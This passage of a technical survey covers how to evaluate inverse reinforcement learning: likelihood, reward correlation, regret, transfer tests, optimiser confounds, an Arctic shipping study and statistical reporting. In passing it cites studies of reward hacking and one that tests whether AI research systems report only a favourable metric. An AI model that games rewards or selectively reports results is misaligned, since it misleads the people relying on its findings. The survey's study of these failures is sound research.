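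Few experiments test the agreement directly. The FrozenLake results in the previous section are consistent with it, since the exact algorithm did best on both likelihood and a measure based on the true reward. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) provides some further support. Li and Burdick simulated 150,000 state–action pairs in each of two small gridworlds and updated 30 candidate rewards, each with a different random start, after every observation. At each point they selected the candidate with the highest likelihood and recorded its correlation with the true reward. This correlation rose as the data accumulated.

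This shows that selecting by likelihood can produce increasingly accurate rewards when the assumed behaviour model is reasonable and data are plentiful. But Li and Burdick recorded the correlation only for the selected candidate, so their results don't show whether likelihood ranked the candidates correctly. Recording both measures for all 30 candidates would have shown how often a reward with a lower likelihood was closer to the true reward.

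## Testing a learned reward by the behaviour it produces

If one learned reward correlates better with the true reward but another gives the demonstrations a higher likelihood, researchers can train an agent on each and measure how much true reward it earns. This shows what a user would lose by relying on the learned reward, but the result depends on the environment and on how well the agent learns.

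### Regret and expected value difference

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward. If π* is optimal for the true reward and π̂ is optimal for the learned one, then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Many IRL papers call this quantity the expected value difference, which *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits to Levine and colleagues. The inverse learning error in the FrozenLake experiment is closely related.

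The four-option example from the previous section shows what regret adds. The true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −2, and the demonstrator never had the chance to pick option D.

| Learned reward for A, B, C, D | Log-likelihood | Correlation with D | Regret without D | Regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | −0.975 | −0.62 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.62, 0.62, 0, −2 | −1.06 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second reward gives A and B the same value, so its regret is calculated for an agent that picks between them at random. Likelihood and correlation each score one of the two rewards higher, but neither measures how much return an agent would lose by optimising either one.

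A regret of 3 still means little without a scale. Skalse and colleagues argue that researchers usually want to know the loss relative to the total reward available, and they prove that EPIC distance does not limit regret in this sense. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks, rescale each return so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1:

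score = (J(π̂) − J(random)) / (J(π*) − J(random))

With D available, the first reward scores −1.4 and the second scores 0.6.

Regret reflects only the preferences that determine the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

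Researchers can also let the agent follow the soft-optimal policy and add its entropy bonus to the return. The resulting soft regret has a direct connection to likelihood. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal, with an inverse temperature of 1 and no discounting. Let π* now be the demonstrator's policy, π the learned one, and V* and V^π their soft values under the true reward. The soft-optimal equations give V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − log π*(a | s) for every action, so averaging over the actions of π and subtracting V^π(s) leaves

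V*(s) − V^π(s) = KL(π ‖ π*) + E[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]

where KL(π ‖ π*) is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. Applying the same equation at every later step shows that soft regret is the sum of these divergences along the learned policy's own trajectories. The expected loss in log-likelihood is also a sum of divergences, but with the two policies swapped, KL(π* ‖ π), and along the demonstrator's trajectories. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations well and still have high soft regret, if it sometimes drifts into states that the demonstrator avoided and then behaves badly there.

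### Reward transfer

In a reward transfer test, researchers freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it, often in a changed environment. The change can expose errors in the reward that did not affect behaviour in the original environment.

For example, the two commuter runs from the first section ended with weights of about (0.28, −0.55) and (−0.92, −1.15), while the driver's true weights were (−1, −1.19). The runs have the same likelihood, and both have zero regret because a driver optimising either reward takes the motorway. Now suppose a longer route with two stretches of motorway opens. The first reward gives motorway driving a positive weight, so a driver optimising it takes the longer route and gets a true return of −2 instead of −1. A driver optimising the second reward stays on the shorter route. Regret in the new environment is therefore 1 for the first run and 0 for the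 second.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL, explain why rewards on state–action pairs are especially likely to fail. If action a in state s always leads to T(s, a), such a reward can contain hidden shaping:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The added terms do not change the best behaviour while T stays the same. If the environment changes but the learned reward still contains the old T, the terms are no longer potential shaping and can change which behaviour is best. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward avoids this problem if the true reward is also state-only and the transitions link all the states in a suitable way.

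"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested whether a learned reward transfers to a changed body, using a simulated four-legged robot. After AIRL had learned a reward from demonstrations of running, two of the robot's legs were shrunk and disabled, so it needed a new gait. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward earned 130.3, while the original GAIL policy, transferred without retraining, earned −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward earned 315.5. The learned reward therefore transferred far better than the copied behaviour, but with the same optimiser it led to less than half the return of the true reward.

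Results from a single changed environment can be lucky. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define transferability by the worst soft regret over a whole set of environments. For linear rewards with a small weight error Δ, their analysis implies that the soft regret in environment P is roughly

½ Δᵀ H_P Δ

where H_P measures how strongly each combination of weights affects behaviour in P. An error that the training environment cannot reveal is costly wherever H_P is large in the same direction. Actively choosing the environments in which to collect demonstrations reduced the number needed by up to a factor of five. In a comparison, every method should therefore learn from the same environments as well as the same number of demonstrations.

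The way a method chooses among rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well also affects transfer. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer to a target environment whose transitions, discount factor or temperature can differ from the original. They point out that the target problem has no definite answer until someone chooses a normalisation, such as fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Two methods could therefore fit the original behaviour equally well but transfer differently only because they normalise differently. Researchers should state each method's normalisation and, where possible, use the same one for all.

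### Equally accurate weights, different behaviour

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) compares measures based on reward weights with measures based on behaviour. The main weight-based measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights. The behaviour-based measures are regret and relative reward. Relative reward is the true reward of the learned behaviour divided by that of the best behaviour. When rewards are negative, the ratio is inverted so that 1 is still the best score.

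In their main example, a robot drives to a goal along a smooth path, and the user dislikes long paths and jerky ones. The table lists the weights for path length and jerk, in that order.

| Weights | Alignment | Reward in first task (regret) | Reward in second task (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −5.84 (0) | −3.39 (0) |
| Estimate A: (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 (0.08) | −3.56 (0.17) |
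| Estimate B: (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 (0.52) | −3.39 (0) |

The two estimates have the same alignment, but A is better in the first task and B is better in the second, where the goal is in a different place. (The paper gives B a relative reward of ".1" in the second task. This appears to be a misprint for 1, since B earns the same −3.39 as the user's own weights and has zero regret.)

Two theorems extend the example. Under the first, the robot can lose an unlimited amount of reward if alignment is even slightly below 1. Suppose one path has an extra length of L and another has extra jerk of 1.4L. These reduce the user's reward by 0.5L and 0.7L, so the first path is better. With estimate B, the reductions are 0.6L and 0.56L, so the robot takes the second path and the user loses 0.2L, which grows without limit as L does.

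The second theorem states that a high relative reward in a training task guarantees nothing about other tasks. If the relative reward in training is even slightly below 1, the relative reward in some test task can be arbitrarily close to 0.

Both theorems describe worst cases, and the features of a particular problem may rule out the most extreme ones. In the path example, both features are costs and all the weights are positive. The relative reward is then at least the smallest ratio of true to estimated weight divided by the largest such ratio. For estimate B, the ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, so its relative reward is at least 0.67 in every task with these two features.

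Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how often the measures disagree by drawing 100 random weight vectors for each of three tasks and treating every vector as an estimate of every simulated user's weights. They repeated this with 40 random seeds. The table gives the mean Pearson correlations.

| Task | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in training and in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a robot among people | 0.41 | 0.44 |
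| Driving a car near another vehicle | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks with a robot arm | 0.45 | 0.80 |

In the car task, the correlation between alignment and relative reward varied widely around the average, from −0.39 for one combination of user and scenario to 0.96 for another. The strong correlation between training and testing in the drinks task shows that a good result in one environment can sometimes predict results in others.

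Since no algorithm learned these weights, many of the estimates were probably much worse than a competent method would produce, and the correlations could be different among good estimates. Alignment also isn't the same as reward correlation. For linear rewards, reward correlation is

ρ = wᵀΣŵ / √((wᵀΣw)(ŵᵀΣŵ))

where w and ŵ are the true and learned weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features over the coverage distribution. Estimates A and B could therefore have different reward correlations despite their equal alignment. But both measures leave out the planner, so neither can show whether an error in the weights will change the robot's path.

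### When the optimiser fails instead of the reward

The main weakness of testing a reward by behaviour is that a poor optimiser can make a good reward look bad. In large environments, researchers cannot compute the optimal policy π̂ for the learned reward, so they train an approximate one, π̃. The measured loss then has two parts:

J(π*) − J(π̃) = [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π̃)]

The first bracket is the regret, and the second is the effect of imperfect training. The second can also be negative, because a weak optimiser may fail to find the behaviour that a flawed reward encourages. A bad reward can then look good until someone trains on it for longer.

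**Exact planning** removes the second bracket, so it is the best option in small environments. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this in a two-room gridworld that rewarded the agent for staying in the inner room. They learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations and solved for the soft-optimal policy of each learned reward. Some of these policies earned almost no true reward, even though the policies trained alongside the rewards had done well. Since the planning was exact, the rewards must have been at fault. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and the reward network had accidentally given some states there very high values. Averaging five reward networks prevented the failures in this environment.

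**Training a policy on the true reward** with the same optimiser, budget and number of seeds shows how well the optimiser can do on the task. In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, the policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward earned −5.43, close to the true-reward policy's −5.19, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward earned only −27.3. The optimiser could evidently solve the maze, so the learned reward is the likely cause of the failure. A correct reward can still be hard to learn from, but here the learned reward's large EPIC distance from the true reward is further evidence that it is at fault.

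A policy trained on the true reward can score lower than one trained on a learned reward. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall of the maze, the true-reward policy earned −6.59, while a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences earned −5.04. No policy can beat the optimal policy for the true reward, so the difference must come from imperfect training or chance.

**Trying several optimisers** shows whether the ranking of rewards depends on the algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 107 hand-written rewards in a gridworld where an agent has to drink before it can eat. Under every reward, the optimal behaviour was correct in at least the easier layouts. They trained agents on each reward with four standard algorithms (PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning) and ranked the rewards by the true performance agents accumulated during training.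 They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Across the six pairs of algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

One reward gave an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the gap was so large, but in 30 new runs the averages were still about 139,000 and 15,000. These scores include the speed of learning, so rankings by final performance might agree more closely. The experiment also used hand-written rewards, so it doesn't show how much the choice of optimiser matters for learned rewards.

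**Comparing learned returns** does not require a true reward. If the demonstrations earn more learned reward than the new policy does, the optimiser has failed to find behaviour known to exist. If the new policy earns more learned reward but behaves worse, the learned reward is wrong, as it was for the spinning arm in the Reacher task.

**Scoring the policy at several points in training** can reveal flaws that appear only under stronger optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards behaved near-optimally. In a blood glucose control task, however, performance worsened when training ran much longer than it had during reward repair.

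When the score is a success rate, researchers should also report how the policy fails. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots that succeeded more often as they trained on a learned visual reward, but also acted on the wrong object more often. Before training, the robots made little progress in most of their failed attempts. After training, some of these attempts succeeded, while in others the robots confidently did the wrong thing.

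### The Arctic shipping study

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues scored the same learned rewards by likelihood, by the routes they produce and by transfer, and the three tests ranked the rewards differently. Their data cover 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one.

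The study asks whether ships have hidden preferences, such as a tolerance for risk, that a model should infer separately for each vessel. It compares three rewards that use the same 20 features:

- a linear reward shared by all vessels, learned with maximum causal entropy IRL
- a nonlinear reward shared by all vessels, which is a neural network learned with a version of AIRL
- the same kind of network with a latent variable, a list of eight numbers that another network infers from three of the vessel's other voyages, learned with PEMIRL

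#### Two changes in one comparison

Researchers usually compare a latent-variable method with a simpler shared reward. Here, that would be PEMIRL against the linear reward, but these differ in both the form of the reward and the use of a latent variable. The nonlinear shared reward is a capacity-matched control that separates their effects. The table shows how each change affected held-out log-likelihood, in nats per decision, with the change in the probability of the observed moves in brackets.

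| Change | Averaged over decisions | Averaged over vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes together | +0.137 (+15%) | +0.231 (+26%) |
| Linear to nonlinear reward | +0.265 (+30%) | +0.411 (+51%) |
| Adding the latent variable | −0.128 (−12%) | −0.180 (−16%) |

In the usual comparison, the latent variable would have appeared to give a 15% improvement, although adding it made the predictions worse. The two nonlinear models ranked in the same order on voyages from later months and in a smaller test in the Gulf of St. Lawrence.

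The training conditions differed. The two nonlinear models learned from the same 1,000 voyages, out of 1,939 available for training, but the appendix does not give the number used for the linear model. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also chose the linear model's stopping point by its likelihood on validation data, while the other two trained for a fixed 500 iterations. If the linear model used more voyages, both differences probably helped it, so they are unlikely to explain its lower likelihood but could have contributed to its better routes. Neither difference affects the comparison between the two nonlinear models.

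#### Results by measure

For the transfer test, the researchers froze each reward and trained a new policy on it with PPO. They then measured how often the policy reached the destination on held-out voyages within 512 moves. The margins are standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Method | Log-likelihood per decision | Destinations reached by a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −1.90 | 9% |
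| Linear reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear reward | −1.49 | 59% ± 1 |
| Nonlinear reward with latent variable | −1.62 | 59% ± 5 |
| AIRL in its original form | −1.43 | 81% ± 6 |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35% ± 24 |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 62% ± 11 |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | – |
| Transformer | −0.93 | – |
| LSTM | −0.82 | – |

The last three methods predict moves directly and have no reward to transfer. The transformer and the LSTM are neural networks that also use the voyage's earlier moves. The LSTM gives the observed moves nearly twice the probability that the nonlinear reward gives them. Its large lead over behavioural cloning suggests that a ship's next move depends on its recent course as well as its current state. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot represent the effect of recent course.

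The linear reward produced routes with the most realistic shape. The researchers compared each planned route with the real one by Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point on either route lies from the other route. When they used the linear model's own planner for all three rewards, the distance was 45.6 km for the linear reward, 947 km for the nonlinear reward and 1,030 km for the nonlinear reward with the latent variable. The nonlinear rewards also gave routes 12 to 14 times too long. In the six examples illustrated, the linear reward's routes follow the right corridor but never reach the destination.

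The route test and the transfer test may disagree partly because they use different optimisers. The linear model learned its reward with the soft planner, which also produced the routes in the route test. The nonlinear models learned theirs alongside PPO policies, and the transfer test also used PPO. Each kind of reward did best with the optimiser used to learn it. Planning exactly, without the entropy bonus, on every frozen reward would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser. With 14,206 cells, seven actions and 512 steps, this takes only about 51 million updates per voyage.

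The linear reward's transfer score also depends on when training stops. It peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, because the policy learned to stay in high-reward cells instead of finishing the voyage. DERAIL includes tasks designed to expose this bias towards longer episodes. A simple check would be to subtract a constant from the linear reward and retrain. If the success rate rose sharply, the problem would be the reward's offset rather than how it weights ice and distance.

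#### What the transfer score measures

No one knows the ships' true reward, so the study cannot report regret or reward correlation. Reaching the destination is a weak substitute for these measures, because a policy that went straight through dangerous ice would count as a success. The features also include the distance and direction to the destination, so a reward that depended on little else could score well. The new policies were trained in the original environment, so the test does not show how the rewards would transfer to different dynamics.

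GAIL's result is another reason for caution. Fu and colleagues consider its discriminator unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the demonstrator, but it did as well in the transfer test as the nonlinear rewards. The study's main version of AIRL has a similar weakness, because its reward is the discriminator's raw output, which would be zero everywhere once the policy matches the demonstrator. The original form of AIRL, which separates a state-only reward from a shaping term, transferred best, as Fu and colleagues' theory would suggest.

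The researchers could not train a policy on the true reward here, but they could have trained PPO on a hand-written reward for reaching the destination. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 81% is close to the most PPO can achieve.

The results for the original PEMIRL code show that three seeds can establish little. The code had the best likelihood of any reward-learning method, probably because of its imitation term, but its reward transferred unreliably, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. In one run, the new policy reached 9.3% of destinations, which the paper describes as below the random baseline, although that baseline is 8.9%. Adding a shaping term to the frozen reward raised the average transfer score from 35% to 43%, so the transfer failed partly because the reward was hard to learn from.

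#### Does the latent variable have anything to find?

The researchers tested whether the features already described each ship well enough to make the latent variable redundant. They removed the nine vessel attributes and retrained all three models. Their preregistered hypothesis was that the latent variable might make up for the missing information, but it did not, and the nonlinear reward's lead over the version with the latent variable barely changed, from 0.128 to 0.126 nats per decision. Both nonlinear models predicted slightly better without the attributes, perhaps because they had been overfitting to particular ships. The linear model predicted worse, despite the study's proposition that features constant during a voyage cannot affect it.

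Changing the latent variable altered the reward substantially, but the variable mostly repeated information the model already had, since a linear regression could predict much of the variation in the vessel attributes from it (R² = 0.63). The ships also differed mainly in speed, and much of that difference disappeared among ships on the same route. Speed is not an action in this model, so a latent variable that captured a preference for speed could do little to improve the predictions.

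The study's own simulations give the strongest reason for caution. The researchers gave artificial ships a hidden preference for northern or southern routes, and PEMIRL still predicted worse than the shared nonlinear reward at every strength of preference. Even a policy that knew each ship's true preference gained only 0.031 nats over one that ignored it. In a second simulation, ships had hidden habits of moving in certain compass directions. A policy that knew these habits gained 0.133 nats, but PEMIRL again predicted worse than the shared reward, and its latent variable separated the two groups no better than chance. The simulations used one seed and ten test vessels, but they suggest that this version of PEMIRL can miss hidden preferences. Its failure on the real voyages is therefore only weak evidence that Arctic ships have none.

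## Reporting both measures so that readers can judge the claim

In the Arctic shipping study, a different reward-learning method did best on each of three tests: likelihood, route shape and transfer. A paper that reported only one test could have recommended any of the three methods, depending on the test. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues reported all three, so readers can choose a method based on what they need the reward for. The following procedure makes such reporting routine.

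1. State the claim: better recovery, better prediction or better behaviour.
2. Name one primary measure before running anything. For recovery it is reward correlation, for prediction it is held-out log-likelihood, and for behaviour it is regret, or a transfer score if no true reward exists. The same record should fix the coverage distribution, the held-out data, the tuning rule and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
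3. Run every method on the same environments and compute every measure.
4. Put all the results in one table, including the unfavourable ones.
5. Give the difference between the methods on each measure, with an interval based on how much that difference varies between environments.
6. Base the headline on the primary measure. If another measure gives a more exciting result, report it as a secondary finding and test it in a new experiment.

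A public version-control repository is enough for the second step. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, the researchers committed every metric, threshold and prediction before seeing the relevant data and froze that version with a tag. They added later changes as dated amendments, then listed each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score.

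*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration matters more when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, though some researchers call it pointless in that case, because cost no longer discourages people from trying many analyses and reporting the best. The same argument applies to most IRL simulations. A dated record lets readers see whether the measure changed after the results came in, although it can't rule out unrecorded pilot runs.

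### A table that covers every claim

This template uses invented numbers. The task has five actions and simulated demonstrators, and the new method changes only the training objective. Regret is scaled so that an optimal policy gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

| Method | Features | Reward form | Scored policy | Fitted inverse temperature | Correlation, visited states | Correlation, unvisited states | Held-out log-likelihood (nats per decision) | Regret | Seeds | Tuning budget |
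|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Shared list of 12 | Linear | Soft-optimal, frozen reward | 1.3 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −1.20 | 0.20 | 5 | 30 trials |
| New | Shared list of 12 | Linear | Soft-optimal, frozen reward | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.48 | −1.14 | 0.23 | 5 | 30 trials |
| True reward | Shared list of 12 | Linear | Soft-optimal, true reward | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | −1.08 | 0 | – | – |
| Uniform guessing | None | None | Uniform | – | Undefined | Undefined | −1.61 | 1 | – | – |

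The last two rows are reference points for judging the other scores. The new method's log-likelihood is halfway between the old method's and the true reward's, but the new method does worse than the old one on unvisited states and has slightly higher regret. If a method also has a jointly trained policy, that policy should get its own row.

Tran and colleagues report most of these columns. They give correlations for visited and unvisited states, ten seeds, the settings they searched, and return as a fraction of the best possible. They also show why the column for unvisited states matters. In their recommender system, they changed the environment so that agents spent more time in states missing from their own demonstrations. For every extra 10 percentage points of time in such states, return fell by about 17 points for each of the two single-agent methods, while LowRank showed no clear loss.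 But they do not report held-out log-likelihood, so readers cannot tell whether LowRank also predicts held-out demonstrations better.

Every blank cell needs a reason, because otherwise readers may suspect that the researchers computed the measure and disliked the result. econirl's gridworld page omits its parameter and regret columns on the grounds that the demonstrations do not identify the reward. It also lists the estimators it leaves out and explains why. Part of the identification argument is too strong, as the section on features explained, but readers can check it because it is on the page. The imitation benchmark reports raw and normalised returns but neither reward correlation nor likelihood, so it supports claims about behaviour but not about recovery or prediction.

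### Paired differences over ten environments

Suppose the researchers run both methods in ten shared environments and average the results over five seeds in each. The table gives the new method's reward correlation on visited states minus the old method's.

| Environment | Correlation difference | Log-likelihood difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
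| 4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 9 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A 95% interval for the mean difference is

mean ± t × (standard deviation) / √n

where n is the number of environments and t is 2.26 when n = 10. This gives

correlation: 0.04 ± 2.26 × 0.10/√10, or about −0.03 to 0.11

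log-likelihood: 0.06 ± 2.26 × 0.05/√10, or about 0.02 to 0.10

The data support the claim that the new method predicts better, but they don't settle whether it recovers the reward better. It might recover the reward slightly worse than the old method or considerably better, so it would be a mistake to report that the two recover it equally well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a wide interval around a non-significant result may mean too little compute rather than equality. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, 27 environments would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. The researchers should plan for about 50 to have an 80% chance of excluding zero when the true difference is 0.04.

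The calculation uses paired differences, as in the two-by-two design, to remove the noise that arises because some environments are harder for both methods. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for language-model tests for the same reason. If each method's log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 0.30 across environments, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen the interval to run from −0.22 to 0.34. That interval includes zero, so the improvement would no longer be clear.

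Counting every seed as a separate environment causes the opposite error. If the five seeds in each environment gave identical differences, treating them as 50 separate observations would narrow the correlation interval to about 0.01 to 0.07. This would look like proof of better recovery, even though the extra seeds added no information. Miller found that standard errors on real language benchmarks could more than triple after accounting for groups of related questions.

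Miller's formula multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples but would make these intervals 13% too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such intervals perform badly in small paired comparisons of right-or-wrong answers. For continuous scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a t interval calculated after a logit transformation, which requires scores with fixed limits.

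A t interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which is hard to verify with only ten of them. Researchers can check the result with a sign-flip test. If the methods are interchangeable, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. With 12 or fewer items, the Python library in *evalci* (2026) tries every combination of signs, or 1,024 for ten differences. The mean correlation difference is at least 0.04 from zero in 256 of these combinations, for a p-value of 0.25. The mean log-likelihood difference is at least 0.06 from zero in 12 of them, for a p-value of 0.012.

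Researchers should publish the difference for each environment as well as the averages. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, small gains on most tasks and a few large reversals can produce the same mean. Here, the new method's two largest gains in recovery came in environments 3 and 7, where its predictions did not improve. Across all ten environments, the differences in recovery and prediction have a correlation of −0.68. The gains in prediction may therefore have little to do with a more accurate reward, which readers could not tell from the averages.

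### The argument over a single score

Suppose method A has a reward correlation of 0.90 and a log-likelihood of −1.20, while method B has 0.80 and −1.10. Adding the two measures gives −0.30 for both methods. This tie is an artifact of the units, because measuring log-likelihood in bits instead of nats multiplies it by 1.44 and puts B ahead. Readers also can't tell from the total that A recovers the reward better and B predicts the demonstrations better.

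Highlighting the most favourable column is no better. If the template's four measures of quality varied independently, a new method no better than the old one would still lead on at least one of them 94% of the time. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tests AI systems that conduct research for this kind of selective reporting. The test gives a system two valid metrics, adds noise that harms one more than the other, and checks whether the system reports only the favourable one. Reviewers can check a paper for selective reporting by comparing the measures it reports with those its published code computes.

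Ranking methods by majority vote across the measures can also fail. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C on correlation, B, C, A on likelihood and C, A, B on regret. Then A beats B on two measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no method wins overall. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, searched a language-model benchmark for sets of three metrics that produce such cycles and found them in 51 of its 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two others, and they found cases of this in 44 subjects. Because they were searching for failures, these counts show that the problems are possible in most subjects, not that a typical choice of metrics causes them.

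A single score is most justified when a competition must choose a winner. Announcing the formula in advance stops entrants from each picking their own measure, and combining several components makes any one of them harder to exploit. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), entrants simulate the movements of road users and are ranked by a composite score that approximates how likely recorded traffic is under their simulation. Collision rate alone would be a poor test because vehicles that never move have no collisions.

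Choosing the weights still involves judgement. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a version of the composite score with nine components, in which collisions and road departures count double and so make up 4/11 of the total. The composite score can also rank entries differently from simpler measures. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes that year's winning entry, notes that the entry whose paths came closest to the recorded ones did not have the highest composite score.

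The case for combining reward correlation and likelihood is much weaker than the case for combining the driving components, because the driving components are all parts of one target, realistic traffic, and the two IRL measures have no common target. An IRL benchmark should preferably publish one ranking for each claim. If it must name a single winner, the organisers should fix the weights before seeing any entries, publish the component scores, and report whether other reasonable weights would change the winner.

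Organisers can also test whether majority voting would rank the entries consistently. Gordienko and colleagues prove that it does if the entries can be arranged in a line so that, on every metric, scores peak at one point and get steadily worse in both directions. In their benchmark, every subject met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, so organisers cannot assume it holds.

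### Separate measures in DIML

In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) distinguish recovery, fit and counterfactual prediction in a problem closely related to IRL. Several agents repeatedly choose actions and learn from their payoffs. An observer who sees only the actions tries to infer the rule that sets the payoffs, such as a congestion toll or a subsidy for contributing to a public good. Their method fits a neural network by maximum likelihood, using an assumed model of how the agents learn.

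They propose three kinds of measure:

- Incentive recovery is the mean squared error in the payoff difference between two actions. They use differences because adding the same amount to every action's payoff would not affect the agents' choices.
- Behavioural fit is the likelihood of the observed actions.
- Counterfactual prediction is the KL divergence between the behaviour that the true and inferred rules produce after the agents' learning rate, inverse temperature and exploration rate change.

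With four agents, five actions and a randomly generated payoff rule, DIML had the lowest error on both recovery and counterfactual prediction. In the toll and subsidy tasks, a baseline given the form of the rule recovered payoff differences almost perfectly, and DIML came fairly close. A version of DIML that assumed the wrong learning parameters did poorly, especially on counterfactual prediction.

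In games with 40 to 300 agents, recovery error stayed very small, but counterfactual divergence grew with the number of agents. An and Du attribute the growth to the complexity of the agents' joint behaviour rather than to worse recovery. This is plausible because small divergences add up. If each agent independently contributed 0.001 nats, the total would be 0.04 nats for 40 agents and 0.3 nats for 300. Reporting the divergence per agent would help test this explanation.

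An and Du report no results for behavioural fit, although they list it as one of their measures and warn that a method can fit actions well while recovering the wrong incentives. A third set of curves, for behavioural fit, would have shown whether that happened here.

### When no one knows the true reward

With real demonstrators, researchers should report held-out likelihood, a transfer test, and a simulation that has a known reward and resembles the real data as closely as possible.

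Researchers can build the simulation by fitting a reward to the real demonstrations, treating it as the true reward, and generating new demonstrations from it. They then run every method on the simulated data and measure reward correlation. The simulation should match the real study in the number of demonstrators, the length of their records and the starting states.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, follows this approach closely. It simulates 73 participants, the same number as in its experiment, and draws their parameters from the values fitted to real people. It saves the results in the same format as the human data, so the test runs every line of the analysis code. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel choices, uses 100 simulated datasets, which also shows how much recovery varies by chance.

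Using one method's fitted reward as the truth favours that method, because its reward class necessarily contains the true reward. Researchers should therefore repeat the simulation with each method's fitted reward as the truth. If each method performs best only on data from its own reward, the simulations do not show which method is better.

Even a fair simulation cannot show whether real travellers follow the assumed behaviour model, because simulated travellers follow it by construction. The travel study therefore goes too far in treating successful recovery as evidence that "the cognitive assumptions hold when applied to real data". Researchers can run a useful check by comparing the fitted model's log-likelihood on real and simulated held-out data. If it is much lower on the real data, people are doing something that the model misses. Researchers can also simulate a plausible departure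 from the model, such as short-sighted planning, and see how far recovery falls.

A simulation can also show that the data are inadequate. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes simulated choices in which a weight controls how much reward affects behaviour. Even with the correct type of model and a known noise level, estimates of this weight and the learning rate could be poor when the weight was low. If the same happened in an IRL simulation, researchers would have little reason to trust the reward they inferred from similar real data.

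In the Arctic study's semi-synthetic data, a ship's hidden preference for northern or southern routes explained 32% of the variation in behaviour at the strongest setting, close to the 33% that vessel identity explained in the real data. But the real ships differed mainly in speed, so the similar percentages don't mean that the simulated differences resemble the real ones. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues scored these simulations only by likelihood, although they had written the true rewards and could have reported reward correlation too.

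### A checklist for reviewers

Some checks take only a few seconds. In the imitation benchmark, for example, GAIL's interquartile mean is 0.957, but its 95% interval runs from 0.965 to 0.970. The estimate falls outside its own interval, which suggests that one of the numbers is wrong.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the primary measure match the claim? | Claiming better recovery because of a higher likelihood |
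| Does a dated record name that measure? | Choosing the measure after seeing the results |
| Do all methods have the same features and tuning budget? | Crediting the algorithm with the effect of better inputs or a longer search |
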